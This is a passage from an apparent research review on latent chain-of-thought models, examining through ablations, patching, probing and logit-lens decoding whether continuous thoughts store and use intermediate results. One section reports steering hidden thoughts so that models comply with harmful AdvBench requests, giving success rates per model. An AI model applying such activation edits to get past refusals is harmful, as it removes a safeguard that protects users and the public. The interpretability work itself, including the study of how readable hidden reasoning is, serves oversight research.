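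Results from the three-mode models are harder to interpret, because continuous thoughts hardly helped most of them in arithmetic either. CODI with GPT-2 gained 5.9 points over direct answers, but in the other three models the difference was between −2.4 and +0.9 points. Cywiński and colleagues, who devised the three-mode design, found a gain of 4.9 points for CODI with Llama. In both studies, a written chain of thought was usually better than continuous thoughts or direct answers.

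These results are compatible with the early-stopping results. A three-mode model is trained to answer directly, so it has an alternative to latent reasoning that the original models lack. Its latent mode can also be much weaker. CODI with Llama scored 33.7% with thoughts after three-mode training, compared with 56.0% after the usual training for latent reasoning. The three-mode comparison may understate what thoughts contribute to a model trained specifically to use them.

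### Are some thoughts more important than others?

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* sets one thought at a time to zero, lets the model recompute everything after it, and measures how often the final answer changes, called the flip rate. On GSM8k, the flip rate reached 10% to 20% or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%. The rate varied from thought to thought, often peaking in the middle. Larger base models changed their answers less often.

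A flip can be from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another, so the flip rate measures sensitivity, not lost accuracy. It also says nothing about the route by which a thought affects the answer. To trace this, the researchers zeroed thought $t$, stopped the model at a later thought $s$, and measured the change in its predictions for the tokens of the correct answer:

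$$W_{t,s} = \text{average of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{t \text{ zeroed}}\big), \qquad t < s$$

They then calculated the share of total influence that ran between neighbouring steps. In written chains it was at least 60%. Evenly spread influence would give 33%, because five of the 15 pairs among six steps are neighbours. The share was markedly lower for continuous thoughts. In Coconut, an early thought often had its strongest effect on the last one.

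A thought can affect later ones directly, not only through the thoughts in between. This isn't very surprising, since every thought can attend to all earlier ones. The measure may also exaggerate these direct long-range effects, because it records changes in the predicted answer. If the answer only becomes readable near the end, an early change will show up there even if it passed through every thought in between.

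Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, go further and call the early thoughts causal hubs. They studied Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Insert all the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written chain from another problem | 95.0% |
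| Turn an early thought towards a vector from a similar solved problem | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought along the gradient that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |

I find "causal hub" hard to reconcile with the first two rows. Nearly 90% of answers stay the same without any thoughts, and keeping the first one preserves only 2 points more. Swapping in thoughts from another problem changes even fewer answers than removing them, so these models seem to depend more on having some plausible thoughts than on what is in them. The two edits in the last rows show that an early thought *can* steer the answer when pushed in a well-chosen direction, but not that it normally does.

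Chang and colleagues also used such edits to raise accuracy without further training. Besides the two edits above, they moved thoughts towards the hidden states of written steps, towards word embeddings, or in a direction that lowers a learned "energy", which falls as the model approaches its answer. Accuracy rose in all 120 combinations of edit, model, method and test, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

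These gains are only modest evidence that thoughts can affect answers, and weak evidence for the proposed hubs. The paper describes the gradient edit as a step that makes the correct answer more likely, but in real use the correct answer isn't known. For Coconut with Qwen3-8B, the accuracies reported from tuning the edits match the test scores, so the researchers may have tuned on the test questions. The paper also gives no results for random edits of the same size.

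### Does closer supervision make the thoughts matter?

Coconut and CODI set no target for any single thought, which Cui and colleagues call weak supervision. They compared them with two methods that do. SIM-CoT trains each thought so that a decoder can recover the matching written step from it. CoLaR trains each latent step to match the average embedding of several consecutive tokens of the written solution, five in these experiments. This is how accuracy changed under the large noise, with Llama-3.2-1B:

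| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% → 10.1% | 100.0% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% |

Supervising the steps seems to make arithmetic answers depend more on the thoughts. *MUX* (2026) cites this study for the broader view that models typically learn shortcuts without such supervision. But SIM-CoT's answers on ProsQA barely depend on its thoughts despite the supervision, so the task also matters. CoLaR's answers depend on its thoughts on every task, but it is by far the least accurate method on GSM8k.

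Cui and colleagues argue that strong supervision limits the thoughts' ability to represent alternatives. They sampled 100 answers per problem and counted the different ones. With GPT-2, a modified Coconut gave 15.8 different answers on average and CoLaR only 3.2. The pattern mostly disappears with Llama, where Coconut gave 10.0, CoLaR 7.6, SIM-CoT 7.5 and the weakly supervised CODI 6.4.

Varied answers aren't necessarily a sign of parallel search, either. In another test, the modified Coconut did the first step as a continuous thought and wrote out the rest. At least one of 100 samples was right for 82% of problems, compared with 62% when the first step was also in words. A majority vote over the samples scored 44% in both cases, so the latent step left more possibilities open but didn't make the model better at choosing the right one. The variety also shrank as more steps became latent,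 whereas a breadth-first search should accumulate candidates.

### General knowledge, harmful requests and personality

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested larger Coconut models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They swapped the reasoning between different questions from MMLU, a four-option test of school and professional knowledge. With written chains, the swap changed 53–75% of answers, and accuracy fell from 63–75% to 24–43%. With continuous thoughts, it changed only 8–23% of answers, and accuracy moved by at most 3.4 percentage points.

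A written chain often includes the answer, so a model that relies on the wrong chain will do badly. This makes written chains a demanding standard for comparison. Still, if the continuous thoughts contained much information the models needed for these questions, swapping them should have lowered accuracy more.

The researchers also tried to steer the models. They trained a linear probe to recognise a concept, such as a harmful request, then looked for the smallest change to a hidden state $e$ that would bring the probe's probability $P$ below a threshold:

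$$\min_{\epsilon, v} |\epsilon| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(e + \epsilon v) \le P_0, \qquad \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

For a linear probe, the best direction $v$ runs straight against the probe's weights. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, the aim was to make the model comply. On PersonalityEdit, which asks for opinions, it was to make the model sound happy. GPT-4o judged the results:

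| Model | Harmful requests: written chain | Harmful requests: thoughts | Personality: written chain | Personality: thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 93.8% | 9.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0.0% | 75.3% | 6.3% |

Changing the thoughts in the personality test rarely succeeded, and the change didn't cause most of those successes, because 3% to 22% of answers already sounded happy before it.

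Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders, which is too broad given how the models were trained. The models in the exchange and steering tests had learned latent reasoning only on PrOntoQA, where Coconut doesn't need its thoughts. That training was unlikely to make them use thoughts for general knowledge, and even less likely to make them store a mood there. The steering procedure also changes a hidden state only if the probe already detects the concept in it, so it may have changed few of the thoughts.

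In a separate experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on data with a built-in shortcut. When C was the correct option in 75% of the MMLU training questions, about 70% of the model's wrong answers on a balanced test were C, compared with 30% after normal training. For HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents, they added a passage about the correct answer that didn't state it. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without a passage, and almost 0% when it pointed to a wrong one.

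The model clearly learned the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show whether the continuous thoughts contributed. Zhang and colleagues note that shortcut errors on HotpotQA rose from 20% to nearly 100% in the second pass through the data, when the first continuous thoughts replaced written steps. A second pass with written chains might have had the same effect, but they didn't train that control.

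*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tracks a model's support for each answer to yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a test of implicit reasoning. It uses only questions on which repeated runs gave both answers. Its score is the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so a 60/40 split scores 0.40. Measured from the model's own output, one answer was far ahead from the first thought on. A probe on the hidden states instead found considerable support for both answers until the last thought, when the score dropped.

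The researchers think the output leans toward an answer before the hidden states commit to one. If so, a test that only makes the model answer early could miss work done in later thoughts. But a poor probe also gives probabilities near 50/50, so part of the apparent delay may just be the probe's uncertainty.

### A chess model that ignores what its thoughts contain

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to explain a chess position in five written sections and then give a move. A Coconut-style curriculum replaced the first two sections with four thoughts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded legal moves, with more reward for better ones. Kshirsagar altered the thoughts before and after this last stage and counted legal moves on the same 100 positions:

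| Content of the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average thought, repeated | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The thoughts contain little information about the board. Vectors at the same position had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 across different boards. Small differences between similar vectors can still carry information, but replacing the thoughts with their average removed those differences and had no effect.

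Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights but not its use of the thoughts. After training, the model's answers still don't depend on the content of the thoughts, though the model is slightly more robust when the thoughts are disrupted.

This model is a poor test case for latent reasoning, however. It found the best move about 10% of the time, roughly as often as choosing legal moves at random would. It also wrote three sections of explanation after its continuous thoughts, so it could do any necessary reasoning there. Each version of the model comes from a single training run.

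### Why the experiments disagree

**A model can solve some problems in a single forward pass.** It doesn't need continuous thoughts for those problems, which would explain why Coconut needs fewer thoughts with Llama than with the smaller GPT-2 for the same arithmetic. A good test would sort problems by the number of dependent steps and check whether removing thoughts lowers accuracy more when there are more steps.

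**A model may be able to answer from cues in the question alone.** Cui and colleagues suspect that ProsQA's repetitive patterns make this possible. In one ProsQA example, the ten tokens that Coconut attended to most while answering were all in the question (excluding one token that always draws attention). In a GSM8k example, most of the top ten were continuous thoughts. Two examples are weak evidence, but researchers could remove the suspected cues from the data and test whether the model then needs the thoughts.

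**The model may have another route to the answer.** The other five thoughts or the question itself may make up for a missing thought, so the answer could depend strongly on all six together even if the flip rate for single thoughts is low.

**Some replacements break the model.** In the chess experiment, random vectors did not hurt performance and zeros destroyed almost all of it, although neither contains information about the board. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also uses zeros as its standard replacement. It tested five alternatives on CODI with Llama, and the same thoughts remained the most sensitive, but weaker replacements changed fewer answers. The ranking of the thoughts by sensitivity is thus more trustworthy than the flip rates.

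Kshirsagar describes a case of this last problem. Switch, a latent-reasoning model for mathematics, also lost the most accuracy when its continuous thoughts were replaced with zeros. On problems that it had solved with latent reasoning, zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, while skipping the latent step lowered it by 19 points and random vectors of normal length lowered it by 9.5. The Switch researchers concluded that the latent step contributes to the reasoning, while Kshirsagar saw a similar ranking in chess and concluded that the content doesn't matter. The results with zeros can't show who is right. Random vectors are a better test, and they lowered accuracy for Switch but not for the chess model, so each conclusion could be right about its own model.

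## Do continuous thoughts store intermediate results in arithmetic?

Continuous thoughts often store intermediate results in arithmetic, and in small CODI models the answer partly depends on them. The evidence is good for problems with two or three steps. On longer chains, researchers cannot decode most of the intermediate results, and they find fewer of them in a larger Coconut model even on short word problems.

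### Numbers among the decoded words

Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's thoughts with the logit lens. In one of their problems, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and 6 times as many on Tuesday, and by the end of Wednesday he has walked 41 miles. The steps are 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28 and 41 − 28 = 13. These are the top tokens from the GPT-2 version of CODI:

| Hidden state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
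|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 24 | ! | 28 | !" | 28 | >> | 28 |

CODI produces the first state at the marker that opens latent reasoning. Only the first six of the seven states go back into the model as continuous thoughts. None of the seven contains the answer, 13, probably because CODI's training data leave out the last written step.

To see how general this is, the researchers took the problems that CODI answered correctly and looked for the reference solution's intermediate results among the top five tokens. They found a match 97.1% of the time for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. They didn't report how often an unrelated number would turn up among the 35 or so candidates, so it's hard to know how impressive these rates are.

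The thoughts may contain more than the decoded numbers. Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results before its answer, as in "20, 7, 27". It scored 34.0% on GSM8k. A version that also wrote the operators scored 35.7%, and CODI scored 43.7%. They conclude that CODI learns something richer from its teacher than a list of results. CODI's higher score could reflect extra information in its thoughts, but CODI also learned from complete equations, which the comparison models never saw.

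### The third and fifth thoughts

A decoded number could be a by-product that the model never uses. In December 2025, Cywiński and colleagues tested this in CODI with Llama-3.2-1B on three-step problems. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, the third and fifth thoughts store the first two intermediate values, and activation patching confirms that the model needs them.

In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens shows 8 at the third thought and 16 at the fifth. Most of the other thoughts decode into tokens with very low probability, and 24 doesn't appear. Across 1,000 such problems, the two intermediate values have a high probability even when the model's answer is wrong, so some of its mistakes probably occur after these values appear.

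In the patching experiment, the researchers filled 20 problem templates with ten sets of numbers each and replaced one thought at a time with an average of thoughts from other problems. Accuracy fell only when those problems had different intermediate values and the patch replaced the third or fifth thought. Replacing thoughts after the fifth didn't lower accuracy, even when the replacements were random vectors.

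This comparison is well designed because both kinds of average come from other problems and are equally artificial, so the damage has to come from the stored value. The researchers also replaced the fifth thought with one that stood for a different second value. The model then gave the answer that followed from the new value far more often than after a random patch, though still not very often. The question still implied the original answer, and the model can work out part of the solution from the question alone.

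Another test removed that second route by averaging the model's activations on the question over 50 versions of the same problem, which blurs the specific numbers. Accuracy dropped almost to zero. Restoring the original thoughts brought it back to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Thoughts averaged from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while thoughts with different values didn't help. The two stored values therefore seem to account for nearly everything the thoughts contribute here. They may not be enough for every template, though. The last step of the team problem, 8 + 16, needs only stored values, but a last step that uses a number from the question would fail once that number is blurred.

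### Do thoughts alternate between storing and computing?

*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) proposes that CODI stores numbers in its even-numbered thought steps and carries out operations in the odd-numbered ones. As evidence, it reports that interfering with numerical features does the most damage at the even-numbered steps, and that accuracy jumps just after the odd-numbered steps when the model is forced to answer early.

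In a small reproduction with GPT-2, the pseudonymous researcher neverix found that odd-numbered thoughts decode as intermediate results and even-numbered ones as seemingly random characters. Averaged over all heads and layers, each even-numbered thought attends most strongly to the thought before it, and later calculations that use the result attend to the even-numbered thought. This suggests that CODI computes 24 at one position, copies it to the next, and later reads it from there.

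Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar alternation in CODI with GPT-2 but not in Coconut. In CODI with Llama, some thoughts held results and others didn't, but they didn't clearly alternate. The pattern may therefore be specific to one model rather than general to continuous thoughts.

The patching results also count against the idea that the thoughts between the readable ones store copies of earlier results. If they did, replacing them with averages from problems with different values should have lowered accuracy, and it didn't. But the test isn't conclusive, because the patch changes only the vector that enters the model at that position. As this vector passes through the layers, attention can still fetch the value from the readable thought just before it and rebuild the copy. A stricter test would replace the vector at every layer.

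Exploratory work with a tuned lens on the Llama model found intermediate results most often at steps 2 and 4. These tests number the thoughts from zero, so those steps are the third and fifth thoughts, the same ones that the logit lens can read. This agrees with the patching study. The result seemed to support the alternation, but it isn't evidence that even steps store intermediate results, because the readable thoughts are odd-numbered when counting starts at one.

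The tuned lens had other problems too. A version fitted to GSM8k text seemed to show a final answer to the team problem, which the plain logit lens had not, but that answer was 10 instead of the correct 24. The 10 may have been the model's own wrong answer or a trace of 8 + 2.

A second version of the lens, fitted to CODI's thoughts, did worse and mostly reproduced the final layer's output. It also failed on activations from outside latent reasoning. When fitted only to the odd steps, it decoded numbers almost everywhere, even before latent reasoning had begun. It seems to have memorised what the thoughts usually encode. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 dimensions, so an affine map for one layer has about 4.2 million parameters. The text version was fitted to only 500 samples, far less text than Kapl and colleagues used.

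### A task with only one route

Word problems usually allow several solutions, which makes it hard to say which intermediate results a model ought to have. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, avoided this by training a three-layer CODI model on a task called polynomial iteration:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

Each step multiplies the running value by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the first step gives 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The second gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39. The model has to output 39, and 22 is the only intermediate value.

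In these two-hop problems, the intermediate value was readable at all six thoughts. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and linear probes identified it with near certainty. Probes couldn't find the last input, here the 4, in the thoughts, but they could decode it at the answer position, where several attention heads attended directly to the question.

Patching confirmed the two routes. Liang and Pan corrupted one input and then restored clean hidden states at a single position. When the second input was corrupted, clean states at the opening marker could restore accuracy completely, and clean states at the first thought restored about 80%. When the last input was corrupted, clean states at the thoughts had no effect, but a clean state at the answer position restored accuracy completely. The model appears to combine the stored 22 with the 4 only when it is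 about to answer, which Liang and Pan call late fusion.

They also blocked the answer position from attending to the two markers and all six thoughts, which cut accuracy to 3.8%. Then they left one of these positions visible at a time:

| Visible position | Opening marker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9% | 87% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 47% | 28% | 4% |

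This table helps explain the results of another test, in which they swapped in the state from a problem with the same last input but a different intermediate value. Swapping the first thought switched 80.1% of answers to the other problem's answer. Swapping the fifth switched only 0.5%, although probes could still read the value there. The model can use the fifth thought, since it gets 47% right with that thought alone. But when nothing is blocked, the answer position can read the original value from the earlier thoughts, so changing a late copy rarely changes the answer.

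Swapping the state at the opening marker had the largest effect, at 90.1%, even though the answer position can't use that marker directly. The model evidently computes 22 there, before any continuous thought is fed back in, and the thoughts then carry the value forward. The two-hop result is strong evidence that continuous thoughts store an intermediate value, but rather weak evidence that they compute one.

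Three-hop problems have two intermediate values, and both became readable. The first appeared early in the thoughts. The second was clearest around the closing marker, which comes after the last thought, and patches for the third input also worked best there. The steps happen in sequence, but only part of that sequence takes place in the thoughts. It also didn't appear in every training run, and in some runs only the later value was readable.

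### What breaks on longer chains

In problems with four or more hops, the whole chain could no longer be read from the thoughts. Only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, was reliably readable, even with 31 hops. Varying the number of thoughts between 1 and 20 didn't reliably lengthen the readable sequence, and neither did adding layers or attention heads.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the past the task lets a model forget. Suppose that the next input is 10. A running value of 3 becomes 31, and a running value of 8 becomes 81, which also leaves 31. After this step it no longer matters which of the two came before. Multiplying by 10 merges the 50 possible values into groups of ten, so only five outcomes remain. In general, an input $x$ merges values in groups of size

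$$d = \gcd(x, 50)$$

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With random inputs from 1 to 49, 59% of steps merge some values. In a long chain, the last such step is on average less than one step from the end, so a model can often predict the answer from a rough summary of the early steps and an exact record of the last few.

If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no step merges different values, so every input continues to affect the answer. With prime moduli, CODI scored only 8% to 9% on chains of up to 31 hops, and the intermediate values disappeared from its thoughts. This is weak evidence about hidden reasoning, because a model that has barely learned the task has no correct chain to represent. A model with a written chain of thought scored 100% with modulus 41 but only 28.7% with modulus 43.

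The division into prime and composite moduli is too coarse, though. CODI scored 91.1% with modulus 48 but 20.0% with 49 and 16.7% with 46, which are also composite. With 49, only multiples of 7 merge values, or one input in eight. With 46, about half the inputs merge values, but nearly all of these merge them only in pairs. The underlying idea about forgetting fits these exceptions better than the prime-composite split does.

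A second task, which involves no number theory, supports the same idea. Each step applies one of eight fixed lookup tables to one of 50 states, and the researchers chose how many of the tables merge states. On five-hop problems, the full sequence of intermediate values appeared in the thoughts when every table merged states, only the late values appeared when some did, and no reliable sequence appeared when none did. On problems with two to four hops, the full sequence appeared even when no tables merged states. Whether the intermediate values appear therefore depends on both chain length and how many tables merge states.

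### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe returned to word problems and asked whether the thoughts contain an entire solution, including the numbers that go into each step. Their first algorithm, backtracking, looks for a solution that is known in advance. In their example, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

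The researchers take the top ten tokens at each state of Coconut with GPT-2. The search then works backwards:

1. It checks that 70 is among the top ten tokens at the answer position.
2. It looks for 30 and 40, the operands of the last step, at earlier states. It finds 40 at the fifth state and 30 at the second.
3. It looks for 5 and 8 somewhere before the 40, and finds both at the fourth state.
4. It looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and finds both at the first.

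Every number comes before the result it helps produce, so the search counts the solution as found. A looser version also accepts numbers from the question as operands, even if no thought shows them. For this problem, the looser version would need to find only 30, 40 and 70.

Coconut with GPT-2 showed the dataset's original solution in 54% of the problems it answered correctly. Allowing other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also allowing operands to come from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models reached 65% to 71% when operands could come from the question, but only 8% to 17% when they could not. Their thoughts mostly contain results rather than operands, which makes sense because the model can look up the operands in the question.

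The rate also falls as solutions get longer. Among correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2, the looser search succeeded for 99% of two-step solutions and 38% of five-step ones. For CODI with GPT-2, the rate fell from 85% to 20%.

When the final answer was wrong, the looser search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In one of these problems, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The question is how much she started with. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut's thoughts include the 40, and 60 is among its candidates for the answer, but the model adds instead of subtracting and answers 140. Someone who saw the thoughts could work out what went wrong.

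Part of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from the test itself. The search can't start unless the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. It always is when the model is right, but it was for only 46.5% to 56.0% of the wrong answers.

As a control, the researchers took five solutions of the same length from other problems and checked whether the search could find any of them. It found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the top ten tokens don't contain just any set of numbers. This control is a bit easy, however, because a solution from another problem may use numbers unrelated to the question. A harder control would use solutions that combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way but reach the same answer.

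The search for intermediate results can also fail when the thoughts are readable. In one problem, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. Coconut seems to add all three numbers at once, so 76 never appears. In another problem, the reference solution writes 30% as 30/100, and the thoughts contain 30 but not 100.

### Finding a solution without knowing it

Backtracking is of little use for finding out what a model is doing on a new problem, because it needs a known solution. The second algorithm, forward chaining, works without one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrate it with CODI on Llama, using a problem in which Ali has won 22 medals, his friend Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The steps to find the total number of medals are 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390.

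1. At each state, the algorithm takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. At the third state this is 17.
2. It lists the calculations that could produce that number from the question, earlier results or the numbers decoded at an earlier state. For 17, it finds 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.
3. It edits a number in the question, runs the model again, and checks whether the decoded result changes as the calculation predicts. Each calculation gets three such tests.
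4. It starts from the calculation that gives the final answer and works backwards, collecting the steps that supplied its operands.

Editing the question helps distinguish between the two candidate calculations. If Izzy has 6 fewer medals, 22 − 6 gives 16 and 6 + 22 − 10 gives 18, and the third state decodes as 16. If only the 10 times in the question is changed to 20, the longer calculation gives 7, but the state still decodes as 17. The correct calculation matches the decoded value in all three of its tests, while the longer one matches in one.

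For Coconut with GPT-2, forward chaining found and verified a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one test, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% figure may be too high, since 5 + 22 − 10 would also have passed in the medals example. The 67% figure may be too low, because a correct step can fail a test if the model makes a mistake on the edited question. For instance, when Ali has 21 medals, the correct answer is 370, but the model gives 367.

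Solutions could be verified much less often when the model was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut with GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps on these problems and is then more likely to miscalculate. If so, the lack of a verifiable solution could be a sign that an answer is unreliable.

### Why the larger Coconut shows less

Moving from GPT-2 to Llama changed CODI's results by at most 8 points but lowered Coconut's by up to 49. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the larger Coconut as not showing its work nearly as much. This is probably because it does little of its work in the thoughts. Stopping it early or replacing its thoughts with average ones affected it much less than it did the GPT-2 version. If Llama does most of the arithmetic while reading the question, few steps are left for the thoughts.

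Size may not be the only cause. The GPT-2 version learned to replace each written step with two thoughts, and the Llama version with one. In the crossword problem, the GPT-2 model's operands appear at one state and their result at the next, which requires two thoughts per step. The Llama version also trained for 10 passes through the data instead of 50, and scored almost 10 points below the accuracy Shen and colleagues published for the same combination. Training a Llama model with two thoughts per step would show how much of the drop comes from size.

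### What the two algorithms can't see

Both algorithms depend on the output layer, which shows only one token at a time. Forward chaining therefore works only on the 460 of 1,319 test problems whose numbers are all different and each a single token. Backtracking covers more problems by accepting the first non-zero token of a longer number, so "5" counts as a match for 0.5, but this makes accidental matches more likely.

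Neither algorithm can read the operators, because they are rarely decodable from the models. Forward chaining tries all four, which is practical in school arithmetic but wouldn't be in a field with hundreds of possible operations. It also needs to edit a number in the question, but a step that calculates the hours in a week, 24 × 7, may use only numbers from the model's own knowledge.

The evidence from both algorithms is correlational, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge. Editing the question shows that a thought changes as the result of a particular calculation would, but not that the model uses the thought to produce its answer. Patching provides evidence of that use for the templates with two stored values, but not for the hundreds of solutions the algorithms recovered. Aswal and colleagues also found decodable arithmetic in control models that lacked the proposed feedback or curriculum.

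### How training makes the numbers readable

All these models learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts are easy to decode. Shen and colleagues tested a version of CODI in which the student was trained only to match the hidden states of a separate, fixed teacher, not to write out its reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 43.7% to 27.1%, and its thoughts no longer decoded into anything meaningful. Training the student on written solutions as well brought accuracy back up to 42.2%.

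Liang and Pan separated the effects of the two parts of the training on 31-hop problems. The last intermediate value was still readable in the thoughts after they removed the loss that aligns the student with the teacher, but not after they also removed the teacher's written chains. The readable values seem to come mainly from training the same weights to write out the steps, and less from matching the teacher's hidden state.

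Models don't always need training on written steps to develop readable intermediate values. Liang and Pan also trained ordinary transformers, without continuous thoughts, on final answers alone. On five-hop problems, a three-layer model developed a readable sequence of intermediate values at the input positions, while a five-layer model showed almost none. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their own methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, with less influence from written language.

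## Do decodable patterns explain how the model reaches its answer?

A decodable pattern alone doesn't explain how a continuous-thought model reaches its answer. Aswal and colleagues found Coconut's search pattern and CODI's alternating arithmetic results in models that lack the mechanisms proposed to explain them. Clearer patterns also didn't reliably mean that the answers depended more on the thoughts. But the researchers' interventions show that the thoughts do influence arithmetic answers, and the size of the effect varies widely between models.

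### The comparison models

Aswal and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small on ProsQA and GSM8k-Aug, with a separate model for each task. They compared these with four controls:

- The placeholder model has learned tokens in place of the fed-back states. The tokens are the same for every question, but each position can still attend to the question and compute something.
- The mixed-stage Coconut keeps the feedback but mixes the stages of the curriculum.
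- A third GPT-2 learned only to write out its reasoning.
- Plain GPT-2 had no training on either task.

The last two models don't normally have thought positions. The researchers added some to see what the decoding methods would find there.

Hao and colleagues included a placeholder model in their original study. It scored 96.6% on ProsQA, almost the same as Coconut's 97.0%, but only 24.1% on GSM8k, compared with Coconut's 34.1%. Feedback therefore seemed to help with arithmetic but not with graphs. Hao and colleagues didn't report whether the placeholder model also showed the search pattern.

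### The search pattern without feedback

To look for the search pattern, Aswal and colleagues gave each model the test that Hao and colleagues had used, in which the model has to continue in words after a set number of thoughts. After one thought, the candidates are one link from the start, and after two thoughts they are two links away. The table shows how often the most likely candidate was one that leads to the right answer:

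| Thoughts | Coconut | Placeholder | Mixed-stage Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% |

The predictions of Coconut and the placeholder model also narrowed in the same way. On a scale from 0 (a single candidate) to 1 (an even spread over the candidates), the spread fell from 0.47 to 0.14 in Coconut and from 0.51 to 0.13 in the placeholder model. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on feedback. The mixed-stage model has feedback, but its accuracy fell with more thoughts. In versions based on Llama-3.2-1B, the placeholder model again matched Coconut, while the mixed-stage model's confidence peaked partway through.

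The early spread is also weaker evidence of parallel search than it looks. After one thought, Coconut and the placeholder model gave all the candidates together less than 0.5% of the probability, so the spread only shows how they divided that small share. The mixed-stage model gave the candidates 97%. In the original search tree, one candidate alone had 33% after the first thought, which looks much more like the mixed-stage model's result.

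Part of the apparent progress from one thought to four could come from how recently Coconut was trained to continue from each number of thoughts. Over 50 epochs, it is trained to write the rest of a solution after one thought only in epochs 6 to 10, and after four thoughts in epochs 21 to 25. From epoch 31, it is trained to write only answers. The mixed-stage model keeps training on every format, which would explain why it lacks the same rise. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

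### Alternating results in arithmetic

For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens to seven hidden states, starting with the one at the marker that opens latent reasoning. They counted how often the decoded tokens matched an intermediate result in the reference solution:

| Hidden state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75% | 1% | 73% | 0% | 71% | 1% | 70% |
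| Coconut | 29% | 73% | 20% | 72% | 30% | 65% | 29% |
| Written reasoning only | 52% | 7% | 41% | 10% | 39% | 12% | 36% |
| Placeholder | 65% | 66% | 64% | 62% | 60% | 59% | 59% |

CODI's alternation also appears, more weakly, in the GPT-2 that learned only to write out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that training on written solutions may produce the alternation. CODI's in-between states often decode as formatting symbols, which also follow the results in written solutions. But CODI also learns to write solutions, so its self-distillation could still strengthen a pattern that comes from that training.

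Coconut's alternation seems to conflict with Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who found alternation in CODI but not in Coconut. Their crossword example may explain the difference. Coconut's operands appeared at one state and the result at the next, so a measure that counts mainly results would rise and fall even if every state held something useful.

The researchers also tested whether the results appear in order, by checking whether each state matches the step with the same number. They found that matches became rare after the first few states in every model, and take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. This test is too strict for CODI. If CODI stores 24 at the first state and 28 at the third, the results are in order, but the test counts the 28 as a miss because it belongs to the second step. Short problems also have no fifth or sixth step for the later states to match.

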